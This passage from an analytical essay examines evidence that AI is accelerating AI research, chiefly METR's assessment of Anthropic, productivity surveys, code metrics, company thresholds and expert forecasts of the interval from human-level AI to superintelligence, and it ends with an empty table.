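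Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch's, because Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and relatively few results connect the two scales. The estimated acceleration also rose quickly, from at least 1.5 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 and then to METR's 1.9. Research may have been speeding up that fast, but the line for the recent period covers only about a year, so each strong new model can also change its slope considerably.

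Forecasters who converted the internal scores into other measures had mixed success. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the jump in Anthropic's index to calculate that Mythos Preview should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for the previous model. METR's tasks were too short to test that. Todd predicted a time horizon of about six hours at an 80 percent success rate, which METR could test. The METR chart that Ramez Naam later discussed shows four hours, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the index implied.

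### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which combines training compute with software improvements. Better research raises only the software part. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

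Her estimate of 2.5 to 3 is right if software used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. If it provided half, compute and software each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, requires three from software, a threefold speed-up. With the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, software provided a little under half, and the required speed-up is about 3.2.

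This step also assumes that AECI scores still rise steadily with effective compute, which might no longer be true. If Anthropic found cheap ways to train models on tasks with checkable answers, the scores could rise faster without an equal gain in the general efficiency of its software. The researchers would then need a smaller speed-up than Cotra calculates.

Next, she accounts for experiments by assuming the Cobb–Douglas case in which labor and compute matter equally. Doubling the speed of software research through labor alone would then require four times the labor, and tripling it nine times, which gives an uplift of four to nine.

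The table repeats these two steps for several overall speed-ups, assuming software used to provide half of the progress. The second row uses 80 percent of METR's measured acceleration, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure to adjust their forecasting model.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Speed-up in software progress | Uplift if labor and compute matter equally | Uplift if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
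|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The range METR considers unsurprising implies an uplift of anywhere from less than threefold to 25-fold, even if labor and compute are equally important. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, the top of the range is higher than anyone at Anthropic reports. Thomas Kwa guesses that a 3.5-fold uplift doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, Cotra's software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 implies a lower uplift, about five to seven.

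If labor and compute were strong complements, with an elasticity of one half, no amount of extra labor could make software research even 2.5 times as fast. METR's result would then be impossible without much more experiment compute. So if AI-assisted labor caused most of the acceleration, METR's result is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck.

### The cost of using up easy ideas

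Cotra also adjusts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner, so that maintaining the new pace takes more and more labor. Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, and AI has to supply the extra labor. She therefore raises her estimate from between four and nine to about ten, though she calls it very uncertain.

The size of this adjustment depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and the returns to research, *r*, are 1. If software then improves 2.5 times as fast for three months, it will be about 1.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Continuing at the new pace then takes 2.5 × 1.5, or about 3.8, times as much research effort as the old path would have required. If all of that increase has to come from labor, the uplift is the square of 3.8, or about 14.

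If the faster pace lasts a full year, software ends up 5.2 times as efficient as on the old path. That requires 13 times as much effort and a labor uplift of about 170. Even if *r* is 2, the uplift has to be more than 30.

It's very hard to believe that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 170 times as productive. Cotra's figure of ten fits a period of a few months much better than the whole year since October 2025. That agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. But it also means something besides AI must explain a good part of the year's progress, unless ideas in AI research are getting harder to find much more slowly than most estimates suggest.

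Faster growth in experiment compute could explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can buy more chips for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. In Cotra's model, for software research to run 2.5 times as fast, labor multiplied by experiment compute must reach 6.25 times its previous trend. If experiment compute were three times its trend, labor would need to be only 2.1 times its own. Even if AI supplied all the extra labor, it would then account for only about 40 percent of the acceleration in software, on a logarithmic scale.

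The threefold figure is invented for the example, but Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much of it came from AI. METR saw internal data that Imas and Garicano didn't, and still guessed 80 percent. But readers can check this part of METR's conclusion least, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

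Cotra asks readers to imagine a tenfold uplift as each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because people have to coordinate and many tasks don't divide. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

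Her larger worry is that the speed-up will compound, because faster researchers will soon build models that speed them up further. A naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the speed-up will keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, which a single year of faster progress is too short to establish.

### Asking the researchers

Anthropic's staff give a figure similar to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

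Cotra thinks her estimate matches these reports surprisingly well. The agreement shouldn't add much confidence in her estimate, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Earlier surveys had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in February to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

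In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output. The Decoder reported that the median answer was four times, but that the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question had been and how long people had spent answering it. It doubted the survey, but the end of its title says that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines.

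The wording matters because employees could mean several things. Suppose an engineer uses AI to write four internal tools in the time one used to take, but would have built only the most useful of them without it. Her output has quadrupled, while the value of her work may have risen by a fifth. Cotra's calculation needs a measure of the increase in useful research.

Records of computer code don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

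In his note for METR, Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic models, the extra code then implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He said that others at METR disagreed.

He reasons that people wouldn't produce eight times as much code if they couldn't use it. If half of a researcher's work is coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding can only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, for instance by letting a researcher test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

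But when code is easier to produce, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader replied to Kwa that a team might now test many more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Its code output would rise enormously, but its useful output would rise much less. AI-written code may also be longer than human-written code, which would violate Kwa's first assumption.

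A controlled experiment would be much better evidence. The Decoder describes METR's proposal to compare the same researchers working with and without AI. Such an experiment is hard to organize, and will get harder as AI becomes more useful, because the company running it would have to slow down some of its most valuable employees.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also tracks AI's role in its research and development with an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level three, AI collaborates with people, and at level four it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work at level four rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Over 90 percent of the work was at level three or four.

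That is a very large change for six months, if the ratings are accurate. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may introduce errors that nobody outside the company can measure. Ghaffary also reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

The index doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up has to come from the other 74 percent, where AI mostly works alongside people. The index would be the same whether AI made those people 10 percent faster or ten times as fast.

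The share of work led by AI can also rise because the work itself changes. If a company starts using AI to run thousands of small experiments that no person would have had time for, AI will lead a larger share of the total even if people still do everything they did before. Those experiments may be useful, but each is probably worth less than the ones people had already chosen to run.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

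On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed human intervention.

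The same announcement contained monthly data on how often OpenAI's models succeeded at real tasks inside the company, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI released a longer and more detailed series in November. Naam based his case against a fast takeoff mainly on these data.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers gave the AI, and for faults in its tools.

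Forecasters had expected AI to handle far longer tasks. They estimated the time horizons of new models from a pattern in earlier ones, in which METR's 80 percent time horizon doubled with roughly every five points on the ECI. Naam finds that the resulting estimates, about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, are 33 and 41 times the real figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

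Part of the gap was predictable, because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. Even if that accounts for a full factor of ten, the estimates are still three to four times too high. Naam thinks the rest comes from the messiness of real work. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out jobs with vague instructions or results that take judgment to assess.

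If the gap stayed constant, the forecasts would only come true later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the real task length doubled every four months, it would reach today's estimates in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He says that between June and October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast.

This is good evidence against treating benchmark horizons as a measure of what AI can do alone in an ordinary working day. But four months is a short time, and the set of tasks wasn't fixed. Researchers tend to give better models harder or vaguer tasks, even when those tasks don't take longer. If they did so here, the measured success rate would have risen more slowly than the models improved.

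Naam's data are also weaker evidence about whether AI speeds up research, because an AI that often fails can still save time. Suppose an AI completes half of the one-hour tasks a researcher gives it, and she needs five minutes to check each result. She spends five minutes on a task when the AI succeeds and 65 when it fails and she has to do the task herself. That averages 35 minutes, so she works about 1.7 times as fast as she would alone. METR found that AI was helping Anthropic mainly as an assistant to people who stayed in control.

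So Naam and METR can both be right about the present. A company could double its pace with models that can't reliably do a 20-minute task alone. But such models would have to improve a great deal before they could replace the researchers, as the scenarios with millions of automated scientists require.

OpenAI's experience raises doubts about how widely METR's result applies. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. OpenAI's researchers also have powerful internal models and use them heavily. If AI assistance could double the pace of research, OpenAI should have seen an increase closer to that, unless Anthropic's models or its ways of using them were much better.

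Naam barely uses Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published anything about real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's figures. He calls this irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace. McCandlish promised in November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. Figures like OpenAI's, broken down by task length and month, would let outsiders test whether Anthropic's models are unusually good at real research or mainly at the benchmarks in its index.

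## Which signs would show that the interval has begun

Even the figures McCandlish promised wouldn't settle whether the interval has begun. AI progress can speed up before AI reaches human level, if AI helps human researchers enough. AI could also reach human level without any speed-up, for example if researchers were already short of chips for experiments. An observer therefore has to track both how quickly AI is improving and how much AI research AI can do without people.

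In the table, a leading indicator changes before stronger models reach the public, and a lagging indicator changes only after people have started using them.

| Indicator | What it measures | Leads or lags | How it can mislead | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | Extra useful work researchers do with AI | Leads | People misjudge their own speed | The company |
| Share of research AI does without human help | How close AI is to replacing researchers | Leads | The few tasks left may matter most | The company |
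| Experiments per researcher | How many ideas a team tests | Leads | Many of the extra experiments may be worth little | The company |
| Experiment compute | Chips available for testing ideas | Leads | It can speed up research without any help from AI | The company; outsiders can guess from total spending |
| Gap between internal and released models | How out of date the public evidence is | Leads | A company may hold a model back because of cost or safety | The company |
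| Slope of a capability index | How fast models improve | Leads for internal models, lags for released ones | One strong model can change the slope | Anyone, for released models |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | Same as above | The test may lack long enough tasks | Anyone, for released models |
| Price of renting chips | What AI work is worth to buyers | May lead | Chips may simply be scarce | Anyone |
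| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Lags | Customers may be moving between companies | Investors, then everyone |
| Employment | Whether AI replaces workers | Lags | Recessions also destroy jobs | Anyone |
| Output growth | AI's effect on the whole economy | Lags most | Bottlenecks can delay it for years | Anyone |

The best early signs are mostly inside the AI companies. At level five of Anthropic's automation scale, for example, AI does the work entirely by itself. By August 2026 Claude hadn't reached that level in any area the company measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rising share at level five would be much better evidence that AI had become a substitute for researchers than the 26 percent share at level four, which got the attention.

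A gap between a company's internal and released models is harder to interpret. The Indian Express notes that METR's data on Anthropic included an unreleased model from 2022, long before AI could do much research. So a company can have an unreleased model without being in an intelligence explosion. The gap becomes informative if it widens while the internal models improve faster. Even then, it understates the company's advantage, because companies also run their models on far more chips than the public can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference at something like 10,000-fold.

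### What outsiders can see

The slope of an index depends on where the new trend is assumed to begin. Forecasting AI Futures gives two of Anthropic's own calculations from the spring. If the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, the company's index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, released only about two months before Claude Mythos Preview, the index was rising 4.28 times as fast. The larger figure depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. A slope is more convincing if it barely changes when the starting point moves by one model.

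How long an acceleration lasts also helps to identify its cause. A hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the one at Anthropic, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that none of these could have kept it going for so long.

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is harder for a company to inflate than a benchmark score. He calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

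Suppose one company has revenue of $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of $10 million and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

Todd also watches the price of renting chips. He put it at about $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, and estimated that one could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If AI could do the work of an office employee who earns $50 an hour, companies would pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip. The price normally falls by about 30 percent a year, but it had risen by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. The rise could be an early sign of more valuable AI, or just a shortage caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

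Another possible sign is faster discovery. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Algorithms are the most relevant of these because better ones can feed back into AI research, while a burst of proofs might only show that AI is good at mathematics.

Employment will probably move too late to give a warning, and so will world output, which Christiano's test uses.

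### Tests that run out of hard questions

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. METR introduced an expanded set in January, but by the end of February models had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure too.

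By spring, forecasters were estimating time horizons from other scores. Todd calculated that Mythos Preview's time horizon should be about 40 hours, which is longer than the longest task in the set, at 30 hours. Forecasting AI Futures had used Anthropic's index to get 87 hours for the same model. The two estimates differ by more than one doubling, a large gap for judging whether doublings are getting faster.

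Once models can solve most of the tasks in a test, their scores usually hide any acceleration. If one model raises the score from 50 percent to 90 percent, its successor can add at most ten points, however much better it is. METR can write longer tasks, but to time a 200-hour task it has to pay a skilled person for five working weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they will go from 40 hours to 320 in a year, so new tasks may be too easy soon after METR finishes them.

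Time horizons could also rise sharply without research speeding up. Todd reports that many people expect this, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might manage several months just as well. A reader of his post objected that a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone isn't necessarily ready to run a million-line project. If the first view is right, a sudden jump in the time horizon would show that AI had learned a general skill, but not that it had sped up AI research.

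### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence against self-reported speed-ups is a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

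Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and even after finishing the tasks, they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The trial provides little evidence about the AI of late 2026. METR's follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR also found that its method no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. AI might halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If she withholds those five, METR will measure no speed-up.

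Developers had also begun running several AI agents at once. If three agents each spend an hour on a different task, timing each task separately gives a total of three hours, although the developer finished all three in one. METR has since tried to estimate time savings by automatically analyzing what coding agents did.

The trial may also have made some people too skeptical. In spring 2026, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Todd cited METR's finding as a reason to doubt them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at about 1.6-fold, which Todd thought would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's November estimate was well above that. It included later and stronger models, so Greenblatt may have been right about Mythos Preview,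 but heavily discounting every survey risks underestimating the gains.

Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's memories, and Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad the total. But the count still needs checking against results. If a company writes eight times as much code while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling at the same rate as before, the extra code hasn't made its algorithms improve any faster.

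### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down what they would count as a dangerous level of AI-driven research. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about which safeguards it needs at which levels of ability. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" by two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
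- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

80,000 Hours explains that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In the filing for its share offering in November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

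That depends on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate, but progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. Suppose Anthropic's index normally rose 15.5 points a year but had once risen 18 points a year for a sustained period. Progress at 1.9 times the normal rate would be about 29 points a year, which is only 1.6 times the faster rate.

The conditions also don't make clear how much of the doubling must come from AI. If METR's guess of 80 percent is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would not be enough if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but it would probably be enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Because the first condition uses the word "expects", Anthropic could meet it before progress had doubled.

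OpenAI's concern with self-improvement goes back to its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which warned of a "concentrated burst of capability gains", according to Transformer. The April 2025 version set two levels of self-improvement capability. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research.

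OpenAI gave two signs, either of which would indicate the Critical level. The leading sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging sign is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

The lagging sign would come very late, long after Anthropic's doubling. At five times the 2024 rate, four months would contain 20 months of progress. By Cotra's simple method, with software and compute contributing equally to progress at first, reaching that pace requires software research to go nine times as fast and researchers to be 81 times as productive.

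Both companies define their own thresholds, collect the data and decide whether they have crossed them. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the scale of its capability index using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the index's scores too high compared with Epoch's. If that raised every score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect the slope, but it would make Anthropic's models look better relative to other companies' models.

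### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's models had already reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40 percent and still given that answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggests adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

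The survey's framing could also have affected the answers. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

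METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But it objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by doing all the programming, running the experiments and analyzing the results while people chose the research direction. The "dramatic acceleration" threshold covers that case.

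Anthropic concluded in its August report that models as of 15 July hadn't reached the threshold. In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning line. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

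METR's review came out 113 days after the date the August report described. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. If its pace of progress had doubled, it would also have made more progress in those 113 days than it used to make in seven months. A four-month wait before outsiders can check a report makes it less useful as an early warning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

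### Three hypothetical readings

The table gives invented values for three companies over two years. All three companies start at about twice the old pace of progress, with AI doing 5 percent of their research unaided.

| Indicator | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift that staff report | 10 rises to 40 | 10 rises to 20 | 10 rises to 15 |
| Research AI does without human help | 70 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent |
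| Experiment compute compared with its old trend | The same | 3 times | 2 times |
| Internal index gain in each half-year | 15, 20, 27, 36 points | 15, 15, 15, 15 points | 15, 17, 19, 21 points |
| Delay before release | 2 months rises to 8 | 3 months throughout | 3 months throughout |
| Office jobs in the wider economy | No change | No change | Down 6 percent |
| World output growth in each year | 3 and 3 percent | 3 and 3 percent | 6 and 10 percent |

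Company A's figures support a short interval driven by software. Each half-year's gain is about a third larger than the last, even though experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, and AI now does most of the research by itself. The public would miss nearly all of this, because the growing delay before release would keep the released models' gains at about 29 points a year, almost the same as before the acceleration.

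Company B fits Naam's forecast of rapid progress without a runaway. Staff say their uplift has doubled, but the index isn't rising faster. They might be overestimating the uplift, as the developers did in METR's trial, or ideas might be getting harder to find at the same rate that AI improves. Extra chips could also explain much of the fast pace. If labor and compute matter equally, tripling the compute for experiments makes software research about 1.7 times as fast without any help from AI.

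Company C's figures are closest to what Christiano expected in 2018 and to Erdil and Barnett's account of broad automation. AI is improving a little faster each half-year, but the economy is already changing while people still do most of the research. World output would have to grow by about 31 percent in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling.

A and B would be hard to tell apart in the first year, even for someone inside the companies. Their gains in the second half-year differ by only five points, while Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6. So one strong model could make B look like A for six months, and a delayed model could do the reverse.

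## How long forecasters expect the interval to last

Any estimate of how long the interval will last is still a judgment, because the signs are so hard to read. Most published forecasts only give a date for the arrival of some kind of AI, but since 2012 researchers have also been asking how long the step from human-level to superhuman AI will take.

### What AI researchers expect

Urban's estimate of 20 years came from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. On Wait But Why, Urban described those surveyed as "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences", though two of the four groups were not drawn from conferences.

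Müller and Bostrom measured the interval from the point when AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10 percent | 60 percent |
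| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 15 percent | 90 percent |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| Everyone | 170 | 10 percent | 75 percent |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 most cited authors were leading experts in AI, while the largest group, with 42 percent of the replies, came from the AGI conferences. That group expected by far the shortest interval. The most cited authors' median date for human-level AI was 2050. If Urban had used only their answers, his interval would have been 30 years, and he would have put superintelligence in 2080 instead of 2060.

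AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016, in surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It counts from a more advanced starting point, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher in 2016 gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent.

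The answers changed little over the next seven years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two-year figure was still 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. The 30-year figure rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022 and was the same in 2023. Drawing a line between the two points, as for Urban's estimate, gives a median interval of 30 years in 2016 and between 17 and 24 years in the later surveys.

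Over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the same surveys' date for HLMI moved up from 2060 to 2047. Researchers apparently did not come to expect a shorter interval after HLMI, though.

Their other answers are hard to reconcile with this. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. In all three surveys the median estimate was a 20 percent chance within two years and 80 percent within 30. So the typical researcher thought such a speed-up within 30 years more likely than AI vastly better than people. Perhaps respondents took "vastly" to mean a very high bar, or perhaps few of them compared their two answers.

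The format of the question may also have lengthened the estimates of the interval. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI in two ways. People asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for its probability within fixed periods put it 34 years away. The interval question also used fixed periods, so its answers could be too long for the same reason, though nobody knows which format is more accurate.

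AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, and the date for HLMI had moved to 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). If the expected interval is still 17 to 24 years, superintelligence would arrive between about 2060 and 2066. That is close to Urban's 2015 figure, even though HLMI is a more demanding starting point than the one he used.

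Some researchers think the interval has already begun. In an online poll of 103 of them in October 2026, 22.3 percent answered that AGI already existed and 5.9 percent that ASI did, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. So at least 16 percent believe that AGI exists but ASI does not. The poll is too small to be a reliable guide to the whole field.

### What forecasters with models expect

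People who model takeoff expect a much shorter interval. Davidson's 2023 estimate comes to less than four years, including the last step to superintelligence. In 2025, he and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

Davidson separately estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defined as requiring a 100,000-fold gain, or five years of progress at a tenfold annual rate. This estimate is not necessarily more cautious than his work with Houlden, which would fit a probability between 20 and 60 percent for a gain that large. He had also allowed for shortages of computing power.

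For a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict how much AI progress would speed up given several hypothetical results. Such conditional forecasts are useful because a later test can show which condition holds. But the samples are far too small to represent either group.

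In the *AI 2027* scenario, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes most of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

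Individual results differed widely from the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75 percent even in February, though the authors considered this method worse.

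At 65 percent of the pace, a takeoff that would have taken one year lasts about 18 months, and at 75 percent it lasts 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the takeoff in their model fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the takeoff's length was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

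This stretching deserves little weight as a forecast of the interval. The grades cover 2025, when AI did little of the research by itself, but the length of the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up research later. A scenario could overestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise in 2025 and still underestimate that later speedup.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In February, the group had judged AI's effect on software research to be behind schedule.

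Assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially, all the forecasters in the group now expect the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

These probabilities imply a short gap between the two milestones. TED-AI can also do AI research, so it shouldn't arrive before SAR. Suppose the chance of SAR in 2027 is 70 percent and the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50 percent. Then in about seven out of ten cases where SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI follows before the year ends. Across the group's whole range of probabilities, that share ranges from half to more than nine in ten.

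| Forecast | Start line | End line | Length | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
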